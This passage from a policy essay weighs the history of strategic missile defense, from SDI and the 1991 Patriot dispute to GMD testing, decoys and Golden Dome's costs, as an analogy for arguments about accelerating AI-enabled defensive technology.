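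SDI is limited evidence for this view. An impermeable shield is the hardest standard a defense could face, and SDI's failure to reach it does not show that a weaker defense would be worthless. Missile defense engineers also had no reliable way to pick out warheads among decoys, whereas many infrastructure operators do not install fixes that are already available. Hendrycks and colleagues note that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be more resilient. This suggests better maintenance could improve defenders' position in computer security, a remedy that SDI did not have.

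*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* places SDI in a long pattern of exaggerated promises, but it combines this with Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. In 1977, a US government report criticized the satellite navigation system that became GPS because its future users had not established that they needed it. Nearly every American military vehicle and weapon system now relies on GPS. SDI's failure in its day is therefore weak evidence about what AI might make possible later.

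Hendrycks and his coauthors also worry about a missile defense that works. Their list of "superweapons" that advanced AI might help a country build includes an anti-ballistic missile system that would take away an adversary's ability to strike back. Their paper therefore warns both that a shield may fail after great expense, as SDI suggests, and that a working shield could be more dangerous than a failed one.

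### The combined argument

None of these works makes the whole case. Combined, their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Historical: heavy spending on strategic missile defense did not overturn the attacker's advantage.
2. Historical: rivals responded with new kinds of weapons designed to get past the defenses.
3. Historical: missile defenses, or the prospect of them, made nuclear deterrence less stable.
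4. About AI: some of the defenses that people now want to speed up share the features of missile defense that produced these results.
5. About AI: supporters of defensive acceleration rely on such defenses to deter attacks and keep the peace, as well as to limit damage.
6. Conclusion, about AI: speeding up those defenses without enough diplomacy and control of dangerous technology would leave people less safe than they expect, and could provoke the conflicts it was meant to prevent.

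Supporters of missile defense dispute the historical premises. If only the first premise is true, the main dangers are wasted money and false confidence. The argument that a defense can do harm by provoking a rival depends on the second and third.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which these authors support least. The Course Correct essay leaves detailed discussion of AI and biotechnology to later essays. Hendrycks and his coauthors give reasons to think that attackers have an advantage in biology and infrastructure, but no reason to think that a rival government would feel threatened by faster vaccines or better-maintained water systems. Critics would have to show that a particular AI defense could protect its owner from retaliation, as a missile shield might, or that it would push attackers toward something worse.

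The fifth premise is unfair to many supporters, since Bostrom and Buterin also want limits on dangerous technology. It fits Clifford's more optimistic view better.

### Where the critics make exceptions

All three works leave room for defensive acceleration. The Course Correct essayist expects even the naive version to do some good, and thinks some defensive work is very promising, especially in biology. One reason is that it is sometimes clear who the defender is. When a lone terrorist might release a disease, the public is always the defender, and the calculations about which side would attack first no longer apply. The essayist still wants close attention to how and where people deploy such defenses, and calls this "careful defensive steering".

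Kunadu concedes that deterrence by denial probably adds little to the danger from AI itself, because developers already have such strong reasons to make AI more general. His diversification argument may apply better to drones or nanotechnology. He also writes that whether a wider range of weapons is worse than a larger number of the old ones depends on the technology and on the cost of expanding or diversifying.

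Hendrycks and his coauthors would spread dual-use technology widely where it favors defense, and restrict it where it favors attackers and could cause a catastrophe. This is close to differential technology development. But they are much less hopeful about biology than the Course Correct essay is, and consider it one of the clearest cases of an attacker's advantage. The two positions are compatible, because a vaccine program may threaten nobody and still be too slow to stop an engineered plague.

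## The case that missile defense was worth building

Supporters of missile defense think the United States was wrong to go without protection it could have had. Their more careful writers want a defense against smaller attacks and do not promise to stop a full Russian one. They can now point to several wars in which interceptors destroyed hundreds of missiles.

### Leaving people exposed

Supporters' moral argument is that a government able to protect its people should not choose to leave them exposed. Soofer (2024), in *'First, we will defend the homeland'*, writes that it "does not make sense" for the United States to guard itself against terrorists, cyberattacks and attacks by land, air and sea, yet fall short against a growing number of long-range missiles. Russia keeps 68 interceptors around Moscow, more than the 44 that defend the whole United States.

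Supporters also worry that, after a small nuclear attack, a president without a missile defense would have to either give in or retaliate and risk losing many more cities. In the Atlantic Council's *US Homeland Missile Defense* (2023), Matthew Costlow and Soofer call this choice "surrender or suicide". They add that an enemy might doubt a president's willingness to use nuclear weapons, but has no reason to doubt that the country would try to shoot down an incoming missile.

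Critics reply that this assumes a working defense is available. Fetter and Wright (2025), in *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?*, see no reason to think that any defense could work well against nuclear-armed missiles, especially intercontinental ones. If they are right, Americans stay exposed whether or not their government buys interceptors, and it would protect more people by spending the money on something else.

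The moral argument also doesn't cover all of Soofer's own plan. Part of the plan would defend nuclear forces and command posts. He concedes that this would give the population little protection, so the case for that part has to rest on deterrence.

### Attacks small enough to stop

The argument is more persuasive for limited attacks. A threat of retaliation cannot deter a launch that no government ordered, so only an interceptor can help once a missile has been launched by accident. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush started Global Protection Against Limited Strikes (GPALS), a program meant to stop up to 200 warheads from any source. Critics can answer that a stray Russian missile would be as hard to stop as one fired on purpose, since it might carry several warheads and its usual decoys.

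North Korea is the main reason to build a defense against deliberate attack. The US Defense Intelligence Agency expects it to have 50 ICBMs by 2035, according to the Atlantic Council. Costlow and Soofer argue that without interceptors, the United States could avoid damage in a crisis only by destroying those missiles before launch, based on warning signs that might turn out to be posturing. Allies might also wonder whether the United States would take risks for them if it were unwilling to protect itself from North Korea.

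Some analysts answer that the threat of nuclear retaliation should deter North Korea too, and that the United States can't afford to try to stay ahead of its arsenal. At a 2023 hearing, Representative Seth Moulton asked how Russia and China would respond as the United States expanded its missile defenses.

"Limited" also covers a wide range of attack sizes. If the United States fires two interceptors at each warhead, its 44 interceptors are enough for 22 warheads, while 50 single-warhead missiles would require 100. The original GMD planners prepared for a handful of simple missiles. Soofer would now prepare for about 100 Russian or Chinese warheads. *Homeland Missile Defense* (Joseph and DeBiaso 2024) sets the upper limit at 200 warheads on no more than 20 missiles. The Heritage Foundation wants to stop at least 100 missiles, which could carry many more warheads than that.

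### What a leaky defense can do

These larger numbers come from the fear that Russia or China, if losing a regional war, might fire a few nuclear weapons at the United States to frighten it into quitting, while keeping the strike small enough to avoid massive retaliation. Supporters think even an imperfect defense would spoil this plan, because the attacker could no longer be sure which targets it would destroy.

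Suppose an attacker fires three warheads at three targets, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of getting through. The chance that all three get through is one in eight, so a plan that depends on hitting all three targets will probably fail. But the chance that at least one gets through is seven in eight, so the defense will probably not prevent a nuclear explosion on American soil, and one explosion may be all an attacker needs to cause terror.

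The attacker could also send more warheads. Joseph and DeBiaso expect this and consider it an advantage, because a rival would have to either back down or launch a strike so large that it risked a full nuclear exchange. The Heritage Foundation argues that a leader tempted to fire a dozen missiles would hesitate to fire more than a hundred. This reasoning works only if the rival thinks the United States might tolerate a dozen nuclear strikes but not a hundred. The foundation calls the logic of a small coercive strike sound but admits that nobody has tested it. If the rival chose the larger attack anyway, the defense would have made the war worse.

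### Treaties and budgets

Supporters blame politics for much of the weakness of today's homeland defense. The ABM Treaty prohibited a nationwide shield for thirty years. Joseph and DeBiaso recount that the Clinton administration called the treaty the "cornerstone of strategic stability" and cancelled every program for more advanced defenses. After the treaty ended, the Obama administration dropped an airborne laser, a planned interceptor site in Europe, and a device that would have let one rocket attack several objects. Administrations from 2002 to 2024 also chose not to give GMD any capability against Russia or China. Soofer thinks one percent of the annual defense budget may be enough for the improvements he wants.

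Unsteady funding can also make interceptors more expensive. In CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, Wes Rumbaugh reports that the price of one version of the Navy's SM-3 interceptor rose from about $9 million in the 2021 budget to nearly $24 million in a 2024 supplement. He attributes the increase to uncertainty about future orders, though he considers it an extreme example.

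The Arms Control Association's *Dome of Delusion* rejects the SDI part of this history. It argues that SDI was not cancelled prematurely, because even a scaled-down version could not meet its technical requirements, and an attacker could have overwhelmed it with cheaper warheads or fooled it with decoys.

Politics can explain why the United States has 44 interceptors instead of several hundred. It explains the decoy problem less well, since Army researchers identified that problem in the 1950s and no treaty stopped engineers from studying it. Not all the cancellations were political, either. Joseph and DeBiaso note that the first Trump administration canceled a redesigned GMD interceptor in 2019 after the project ran into technical problems.

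### The combat record

Supporters' best evidence comes from regional defenses, whose reputation has improved greatly since the dispute over the Patriot interceptors' performance in the 1991 Gulf War. Karako writes in *The Enduring Role of Fires on the Modern Battlefield* that nearly every American and Israeli missile defense system has recently succeeded in combat. GMD is the exception, because nobody has fired an ICBM at the United States. In the Red Sea, US Navy ships engaged more than 400 drones and missiles launched by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, using about 200 interceptors of two types.

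The counts vary in quality. Fetter and Wright, who are critics, used videos and reports of impacts. The figures in *The Golden Dome Is a Golden Opportunity for the United States* come from JINSA, a Washington institute that supports the program. The main numbers for 2026 come from the militaries that fired the interceptors, as reported in The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?* (2026) and the Emirati newspaper Aletihad.

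| Attack | Missiles | Share stopped | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia on Ukraine, 2022–2025 | all types, total not given | about 84% | CSIS, in Karako |
| Iran on Israel, April 2024 | 50–70 ballistic missiles that threatened Israel | 80–87% | Fetter and Wright |
| Iran on the Tel Aviv area, October 2024 | 50–65 ballistic missiles | at most 80–86% | Fetter and Wright |
| Iran on Israel, June 2025 | 574 ballistic missiles fired, 273 intercepted | 85% of attempts | JINSA |
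| Iran on the United Arab Emirates, to mid-March 2026 | 262 ballistic missiles detected, 241 destroyed | 92% | Emirati defense ministry, in Aletihad |
| Iran on Israel, February–April 2026 | about 650 ballistic missiles fired | about 92% as of late March | Israeli military, in The New Arab |

The interceptors worked, even by the critics' numbers. But high official figures can include missiles and drones that were easy to stop or never arrived. After Iran's April 2024 attack, the Israeli military said it had intercepted 99 percent of the drones and missiles. Aircraft shot down nearly all of the slow drones, and about half of the ballistic missiles failed on their own.

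Payne (2025), in *The Twelve-Day War*, reports that Israel stopped about 90 percent of the missiles Iran fired in June 2025, or up to 470. JINSA counts only 273 interceptions and 49 hits on populated areas or critical sites, which leaves 252 missiles that presumably malfunctioned or fell where they did little harm. Payne's estimate of the lives and property saved may therefore be too high, though the defense clearly saved many people.

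Iran also learned from its failures. In October 2024, it sent no slow drones, which would have given Israel early warning, and fired its ballistic missiles close together at a few targets. About 45 hit the ground in Israel, compared with nine or ten in April, according to Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors*. In 2026, half of Iran's missiles carried cluster warheads, which scatter small bombs before an interceptor can reach the warhead. Iranian missiles killed 20 people in Israel that spring and injured about 7,000. Israeli authorities have released only fragmentary data, so outsiders cannot say how much the new warheads lowered the interception rate.

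American bases fared worse than the table might suggest. According to Ellison's *The Failure of the Joint Force's Roles and Responsibilities in Missile Defense*, Iran targeted 20 bases and facilities in eight countries, killed seven American soldiers, and made four strikes on the radars that guide Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) interceptors. Ellison leads a missile defense advocacy group, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the defenses' failures. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, still judges the air defense campaign largely successful because the attacks did not diminish American and allied operations.

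Payne also argues that defenses limited the fighting, because without them Israel would have had to attack Iran much more extensively to destroy the missiles on the ground. Fetter and Wright partly agree. They think such protection can be strategically important, and recall that in 1991 commanders redirected up to a third of scheduled air missions to hunting Iraqi missile launchers.

But limited defenses can also encourage an attack, because a country that expects its defenses to become less adequate has a reason to strike early. Arms Control Wonk suggests that the strain of October 2024 probably pushed Israel toward striking Iran's launchers in June 2025. Payne himself believes that Israeli leaders must have considered how quickly Iran was adding missiles compared with the supply of interceptors.

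### Running out of interceptors

Each interception is expensive. Fetter and Wright put the price of an interceptor at about $1 million for Israel's David's Sling and $2–4 million for Arrow-3, which intercepts missiles above the atmosphere. A THAAD interceptor costs about $15 million. According to Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (2026), CSIS now puts the SM-3 at $28.7 million.

Payne calls it "absurd" to require that an interceptor cost no more than the missile it destroys. In battle, the relevant comparison is with the value of the missile's target, which in Karako's example is a $2 billion warship. That is a good reason to fire an interceptor already on board, but it doesn't settle whether a country can keep buying enough interceptors in a long contest.

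The 2026 Iran war showed how quickly interceptor stocks can fall. CSIS estimated that in 39 days US forces used 1,060 to 1,430 of about 2,330 Patriot interceptors, and 190 to 290 THAAD interceptors, according to *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026). Stockpile sizes are secret, so CSIS works from budget documents and reports of use. It first put the prewar THAAD stock at about 360, then raised that to 452. By late July, after fighting had resumed, it estimated that 234 to 278 THAAD and 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors were left, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported.

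Factories cannot quickly make up the shortfall. The United States received only 172 Patriot interceptors in fiscal year 2026, and CSIS does not expect stocks to recover until 2029, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026). Meanwhile, Ukraine was urgently asking for more interceptors. Supporters conclude that the United States should have bought more earlier. Critics can reply that an attacker may win by continuing to fire.

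### Why intercontinental missiles are harder to stop

The regional record is weak evidence about whether a homeland defense would work. Arrow-2 batteries at two or three sites can cover Israel's entire population, but the United States has 470 times Israel's area. Arrow-2 also reportedly handles targets moving at up to about 3 km per second, less than half the speed of an ICBM warhead. Interceptors that work higher up can engage faster missiles, and an SM-3 destroyed an ICBM-type target in a 2020 test. But Iran's missiles carried no decoys or other countermeasures, and Fetter and Wright expect any long-range nuclear missile to carry them.

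The closest comparison to GMD is combat above the atmosphere, where the record is less impressive. Arms Control Wonk estimates that in October 2024 Israel and the United States fired 30 interceptors at missiles in space and stopped at most 15 of 180. They may have aimed two interceptors at each missile they targeted and hit every target, but that still left at least 165 missiles for lower layers of defense. The United States has no comparable lower layer covering its whole territory.

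Defense against nuclear warheads also has to meet a higher standard. The October attack caused about $50 million in insured damage and very few serious injuries, partly because people had time to take shelter. If a homeland defense matched Israel's success rate of 80 to 85 percent against the 100 warheads in Soofer's plan, 15 to 20 nuclear weapons would still get through. Payne accepts that even a 90 percent success rate could leave intolerable destruction in an attack with thousands of warheads. He argues that attacks of that size are the ones the threat of retaliation is most likely to deter, and that defenses would be most useful against smaller ones.

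### The cost of going without

Supporters would say the lesson for AI is that an imperfect defense should be judged against the harm people would suffer without it. A hospital that uses software to find security flaws is safer than one that does not, even if the software misses one flaw in five. A vaccine that arrives a month into an epidemic cannot help the first victims, but more people would fall ill if it were never developed.

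Critics would also compare missile defense with other uses of the same money. Fetter and Wright attribute the low damage in Israel mainly to inaccurate missiles, conventional warheads, shelters and Iran's choice of targets, although interceptors helped. Karako, who supports missile defense, thinks the Pentagon could strengthen air bases and command centers much sooner than it could build large numbers of laser weapons. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI security tool should likewise ask whether reliable backups would protect its patients better.

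## Did missile defense perform as claimed?

Nobody has ever fired an ICBM at a defended homeland, so claims about strategic missile defense have to be checked against tests, audits and physics. Critics who call missile defense an expensive failure are broadly right about the American homeland system, though some have claimed more than they could prove.

Before the extravagant promises of SDI, officials were sometimes frank about the limits of missile defense. In January 1967, President Johnson asked past and present science advisers and Pentagon research chiefs whether a national defense would work against the Soviet Union. They overwhelmingly said no, according to Sankaran and Fetter in *Defending the United States*, a study of why later homeland defenses went wrong. Nixon was just as frank in 1969, saying that the country could not adequately defend its cities without an unacceptable loss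 of life.

### The X-ray laser and the Homing Overlay test

Reagan's hope of making nuclear weapons obsolete was not based on a technical study. In *A Shield in Space?* (1989), Lakoff and York write that he announced SDI without consulting his cabinet, and that no specialists in defense technology reviewed the decision first. York had been the Pentagon's first director of research and engineering. Lakoff and York contrast SDI with the hydrogen bomb, which even scientists who opposed it had given a 50 percent chance of working within five years. The design that planners later developed from Reagan's speech had a much smaller goal. According to CSIS, its first phase aimed to stop 40 percent of the first wave of Soviet missiles.

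The most extreme claims were about the X-ray laser. Physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wanted to surround a nuclear bomb with thin metal rods. In the instant before the explosion destroyed them, the rods would turn part of its energy into narrow beams of X-rays, which could destroy missiles thousands of kilometers away. Edward Teller, the physicist best known for his work on the hydrogen bomb, promoted the idea to the Reagan administration. In December 1983, he wrote to the president's science adviser that the laser was entering its engineering phase. A year later, he told officials that a single desk-sized device might shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force.

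Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons program, thought the claims in Teller's letters went far beyond the evidence. He drafted corrections, but the laboratory's director would not let him send them, and Woodruff resigned his post in 1985. Because the research was secret, outside physicists could not easily challenge the claims either. Some of the beam's apparent brightness in underground tests turned out to come from the measuring instruments. The government ended the program in 1992 without having produced a weapon.

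The Homing Overlay Experiment was a real achievement, although the Army had made the test easier than it looked. Earlier American interceptors carried nuclear warheads because engineers could not steer them accurately enough to hit a target directly. The experiment's interceptor was designed to find a mock warhead by its heat and ram it. After three failures in 1983, the fourth interceptor hit its target in June 1984, more than 160 km up and at a closing speed of about 6 km per second.

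In 1993, The New York Times reported accusations that officials had rigged the 1984 test. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, investigated and published its findings in 1994. The Army had planned to deceive the Soviet Union by setting off an explosive on the target if an interceptor passed close by without hitting. But the early misses were too wide for the trick to work, and officials dropped the plan before the successful flight. GAO concluded that the hit was genuine.

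Its auditors also found that the Army had heated the target and turned it side-on to the interceptor. These and other changes more than doubled the target's infrared signal compared with the realistic target in the original plan. The hit was not a fake, as some people had claimed it was, but the Defense Department had not told Congress about the changes. Members who took the hit as evidence that the interceptor could hit a real warhead therefore did not know how much the Army had helped the interceptor.

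### Patriot in 1991

Patriot is a regional defense, not a strategic one, but the argument over its performance in the 1991 Gulf War is the best-documented case of an official success rate being discredited. The Army originally designed Patriot to shoot down aircraft, and rushed it to the Gulf to stop Iraq's Scud missiles. In February 1991, President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, which makes Patriot, that the system had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds.

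The Army lowered its claims for the Patriot once its staff began looking at the evidence. By April 1992, the project manager claimed success against 70 percent of the Scuds. *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), GAO's testimony to Congress that month, reported that the two main documents behind this figure did not support it. In September, a fuller GAO audit found strong evidence of a kill, such as Patriot fragments embedded in a disabled Scud, in about 9 percent of cases. Another 16 percent had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot came close. The Army had not collected the data needed to determine what happened in the rest.

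Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further, arguing that Patriot had not destroyed any Scud warheads or reduced damage in the areas it was protecting, according to GAO's summary in *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992). He relied on about 140 videos by television crews, which the Army had ignored. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) describes many clear misses and a few hits that failed to destroy the warhead.

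Video can show a Scud continuing to the ground and blowing up, but it may not show the moment when an interceptor explodes beside it. A camera takes 25 or 30 pictures a second, and a Scud falling at about 2 km per second travels some 70 meters between pictures. A panel of physicists under Jeremiah Sullivan examined the technical objections to the videos and found them "largely wanting". It also found that the Army's scores and the video evidence flatly contradicted each other, and thought that the Army should have used the videos. Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999) published a long reply, so the technical dispute was still going eight years after the war.

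The evidence supports a low success rate, but not Postol's zero. GAO's strong cases are hard to reconcile with complete failure, and a House committee's finding of little evidence that Patriot had hit "more than a few" Scuds allows for a few hits. The Army's method was also weak, because its evaluators sometimes counted a dud warhead on the ground as the result of an interception, even though Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up in the air and landed as duds. The nine evaluators included officials from Patriot's program office.

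The Gulf War exposed faults in Patriot that engineers could fix. On February 25, 1991, a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after the Patriot battery there failed to track it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a software error that made the system's calculation of a target's position less accurate the longer the computer ran. The battery had been on for more than 100 hours, so its radar searched the wrong part of the sky. Two weeks before the attack, Army officials had received Israeli data showing a loss of accuracy. Later versions of Patriot have a much better combat record.

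### The homeland system

GMD, the homeland system in Alaska and California, went into service before it worked reliably. President George W. Bush wanted it running by 2004, so his administration exempted it from the Pentagon's usual requirement that a weapon pass flight tests before the government buys it. Many of the designs engineers used existed only as prototypes. According to the American Physical Society group, most of the interceptors went into their silos before any interceptor of that design had passed an intercept test.

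Since 1999, the interceptors have destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests. That is a 55 percent success rate, but with so few tests, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 77 percent.

The tests took place under favorable conditions. Only two of them used a target with the range of an ICBM. In every successful test, officials had chosen a time of day when the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. Officials have never tested the system against several missiles at once, and have fired more than one interceptor at a target only once. The Pentagon's testing office has consistently rated the tests low in realism.

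The kill vehicle, the part that separates from the rocket and rams the warhead, has been a persistent weakness. The Missile Defense Agency made seven major attempts to fix it in about 15 years. The last, the Redesigned Kill Vehicle, ended in August 2019 after its cost tripled. The Defense Department judged its design problems "insurmountable or cost-prohibitive to correct", as Sankaran and Fetter recount. The agency is developing a new interceptor instead. It expects to spend $18 billion on 31 of them, ten for testing and 21 for use. That is about $580 million each, compared with about $70 million for each present interceptor.

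The whole system will cost around $90 billion. In the early 2000s, CBO estimated that three sites with 375 interceptors, able to handle complex countermeasures, would cost at most $64 billion through 2015, according to Inside Defense. The two sums cover different years and are not in the same year's dollars, so the difference between them is not an exact overrun. Still, the United States has only 44 interceptors, when it expected hundreds for roughly that much money.

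Performance has improved. The interceptors hit their targets in all four tests between 2014 and 2023. If the true success rate were still 50 percent, four straight hits would happen only one time in 16. In 2024, the Pentagon's testing director concluded that GMD, with its full set of sensors, had shown that it could defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The physicists grant that it may offer some protection against the simplest attacks, but they expect its capability to remain low for 15 years because they doubt that North Korea will keep its countermeasures simple.

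### Why decoys are so hard to spot

The physicists are doubtful mainly because of decoys. A warhead is about a meter long and weighs hundreds of kilograms, while a balloon of the same size, made of thin metal-coated plastic, may weigh less than one kilogram. In space, there is no air to slow the balloon more than the warhead, so the two travel together until the end of midcourse.

Defenders hundreds of kilometers away cannot weigh an object and can only measure how it reflects radar, how warm it appears and how it moves. Radar waves bounce off a balloon's metal skin, so they do not show whether anything is inside. The balloon's apparent temperature depends largely on its coating, which the attacker chooses. The attacker can also distribute the weight in a decoy so that it spins or wobbles as a warhead would.

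The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon and release it among other balloons of different shapes and temperatures, which removes the need for a good imitation. Searching for the object that looks like a warhead is then pointless, because none of them does. Engineers call this anti-simulation. The physicists think a country might be able to test such a balloon adequately in ground facilities, out of sight, but might need to flight-test a lookalike decoy where others could watch.

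The interceptor's own sensor detects the cloud of objects only about a minute before impact, as points of light. At a closing speed of 10 km per second, the cloud is then 600 km away, and a one-meter warhead looks as small as a pea seen from 3 km. The sensor can make out shapes only in the last few seconds. Ground radars can track the objects for longer, but the sharpest one, on a floating platform in the Pacific, has such a narrow field of view that it cannot follow several missiles at once.

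In the 1960s, the Army's Nike-X program tried to solve the problem of decoy balloons with Sprint, an interceptor fast enough to wait until the atmosphere had stripped the balloons away. But defending the whole country this way would have required many sites.

GMD has hardly been tested on telling warheads from decoys. When tests included decoys, these were much brighter or much dimmer than the target, and engineers had programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference. As of 2021, no test had included complex countermeasures. It is not publicly known which countermeasures North Korea has developed, but the country has shown that it can deliberately break up a spent rocket stage, which could produce many fragments that look like warheads to radar. In 1999, American intelligence agencies expected new missile powers to have simple balloon decoys by the time they flight-tested ICBMs.

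North Korea could also set off a warhead in space to blind the defense. A one-megaton explosion 400 km up would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 km across. The long-range radars that GMD relies on for tracking could not follow objects in or behind it.

### How many interceptors would be enough

Even without decoys, stopping every warhead takes a very large number of interceptors. Suppose an attacker launches 100 warheads, roughly what a single Russian submarine could carry on 16 missiles, according to *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026). Suppose also that each shot has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target, close to GMD's record in easy tests, and that one miss does not make another more likely.

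If the defender fires five interceptors at each warhead, each warhead has a 1 in 32 chance of surviving (0.5^5). The chance of stopping all 100 warheads is then (1 − 1/32)^100, or about 4 percent, and on average about three get through. With ten interceptors per warhead, each warhead's chance of surviving falls to 1 in 1,024, and the chance of stopping all 100 rises to about 91 percent.

If each warhead travels with ten convincing decoys, the defender has 11 objects to shoot at instead of one and needs 11 times as many interceptors.

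| Shots per object | Chance of stopping all 100 warheads | Interceptors, no decoys | Interceptors, ten decoys per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 4% | 500 | 5,500 |
| 10 | about 91% | 1,000 | 11,000 |

GMD's crews would fire four or five interceptors at each object they could not identify, so one missile carrying a warhead and ten good decoys could use up all 44 interceptors.

The defender could use far fewer interceptors by firing one at a time and checking the result before firing again. With a 50 percent chance per shot, a limit of ten shots and reliable checks, the average would fall from ten shots per warhead to about two. The 100 warheads would then take about 200 interceptors instead of 1,000. But GMD has never been tested this way, and it does not appear to have sensors that could reliably confirm that a warhead has been destroyed. There may also be too little time to fire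 and check ten times.

In 2017, President Trump said that American missiles could knock out an incoming missile 97 percent of the time. Four shots, each with a 58 percent chance of hitting, would give about that figure if the shots were independent. Independence is the most doubtful assumption in this calculation. It fails if every interceptor has the same design flaw, or if all of them chase the same decoy.

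Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a shared flaw that makes every interceptor miss. The chance of stopping all 100 warheads can't exceed 90 percent, however many interceptors the defender fires. With ten shots at each warhead, this risk lowers the chance of stopping them all from 91 to about 82 percent. If the flaw exists, all 100 warheads get through, rather than the one or two a defender would otherwise expect when the defense fails.

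### Golden Dome's price and promises

When Trump announced his plan for Golden Dome in May 2025, he spoke of "forever ending" the missile threat to the country. Science News' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle* reports that he put the cost at $175 billion and said the system would be operational before his term ended in January 2029. A year later, the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

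Interceptors in space account for about 60 percent of that total. They would have to orbit so low that thin air would drag them down within about five years. SpacePolicyOnline reports that CBO assumed a cost of $22 million for each of the 7,800 satellites needed to engage ten missiles at once, and nearly 1,600 replacements a year. At that price, the replacements would cost about $35 billion a year.

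The American Physical Society group had similarly estimated that stopping ten North Korean missiles launched together would take about 4,000 interceptors in orbit for slow-burning Hwasong-15s and about 16,000 for faster-burning Hwasong-18s. In both cases, ten missiles require ten times as many interceptors as one. By CBO's figures, then, each missile an enemy adds to the salvo would force the United States to buy about 780 more satellites, at an initial cost of about $17 billion, which is far more than any ICBM costs.

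General Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, rejected CBO's $1.2 trillion estimate of its cost. "They're not estimating what we're building," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *CBO’s $1.2 trillion Golden Dome estimate based on bad data* (2026). He argued that CBO had taken old, labor-intensive systems meant for defending small areas abroad, multiplied them to cover the whole country, and ignored 20 years of progress in space technology. His own estimate was $185 billion.

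Part of this is fair. CBO's analysts said they had priced a hypothetical system because the Pentagon had not released its plans. Karako told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the analysts do not know what Golden Dome will cost "and to their credit, they say so". Critics who call $1.2 trillion the cost of Golden Dome are therefore overstating what CBO found. The two figures also cover different periods, ten years for Guetlein's and 20 for CBO's.

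But the rebuttal leaves most of the gap unexplained. Defense One (2026) reported that without any interceptors in space, CBO's system would still cost $448 billion and would no longer meet the terms of Trump's order. Guetlein himself said that nobody had yet shown that a space-based interceptor could work from start to finish, or be affordable in large numbers. He considers this a problem of economics, not physics, but the economics may decide whether a system that would need thousands of satellites is ever built.

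Outsiders cannot settle the argument, because the program has kept its design largely secret. Guetlein said in May that CBO had not asked his office for more details, according to Payload. In August, a CBO director said the Pentagon had refused his agency's requests for briefings. They may have meant different requests.

The program's goals have since become more modest. In May, Guetlein promised an operational system to protect the entire homeland by the summer of 2028. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that in September he described the 2028 system as a first stage, which would defend against attacks by "rogue" nations and surprise strikes on the country's leaders and be built mostly by connecting existing equipment. A second stage with new technology would follow by 2035, six years after the date Trump gave for the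 whole system.

The early test results are modest too. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons. Twelve companies working on space-based interceptors passed a first round of ground tests by August, and flight tests will begin in 2027. The Space Force pays them prizes for passing each stage and will consider large orders only afterwards, which is a better procedure than the one that produced GMD.

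### Why the claims outran the results

The same mistakes recurred under different presidents and with different technology, so individual dishonesty cannot be the main explanation. Sankaran and Fetter trace GMD's failings to its rushed deployment, which they blame on domestic politics, overconfidence in technology and fear of North Korea. These pressures explain why presidents wanted a shield quickly, but they don't fully explain why so many people kept believing that it worked.

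Some of the secrecy around missile defense is justified, but it also allows officials to dismiss criticism without showing where it is wrong. Golden Dome's defenders disputed the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate but declined to say how, according to Defense One's *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate* (2026). In 2010, Congress ordered a study by JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, on how well American defenses could tell warheads from decoys. The public waited seven years for an unclassified summary.

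The tests also lack a real opponent, who would study the defense and choose the countermeasure it handled worst. GMD's testers know roughly what is coming and when. The Missile Defense Agency relies heavily on computer simulations to fill in for the tests it cannot afford, but it wrote the simulated threats itself. GAO found in 2018 that the Defense Intelligence Agency had not validated them. The simulated threats are therefore likely to have the weaknesses that the designers expected.

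Managers have reasons to choose tests they expect to pass over more realistic ones. Each GMD test costs $200 million to $300 million, and a public failure could endanger the next budget. The Missile Defense Agency also says that testing discourages other countries from building missiles by showing that the United States can shoot those missiles down. A failed test would weaken that deterrent.

Officials also have to persuade Congress to pay for a system before it exists. In August 2026, Guetlein warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made its funding a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). Optimism does not always secure funding. In November, Senate appropriators slashed a $17 billion request for the program in a draft bill (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft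 bill*).

Finally, strategic defenses get almost no practice. The Navy tested its Trident II missile dozens of times before putting it into service in 1990 and still fires about five a year, while GMD has averaged less than one intercept test a year. GMD also lacks Patriot's experience in war. The Dhahran error appeared only after a battery had run continuously for days, as batteries do in combat. A similar fault in GMD could stay hidden until an attack, when nobody would have time to fix it.

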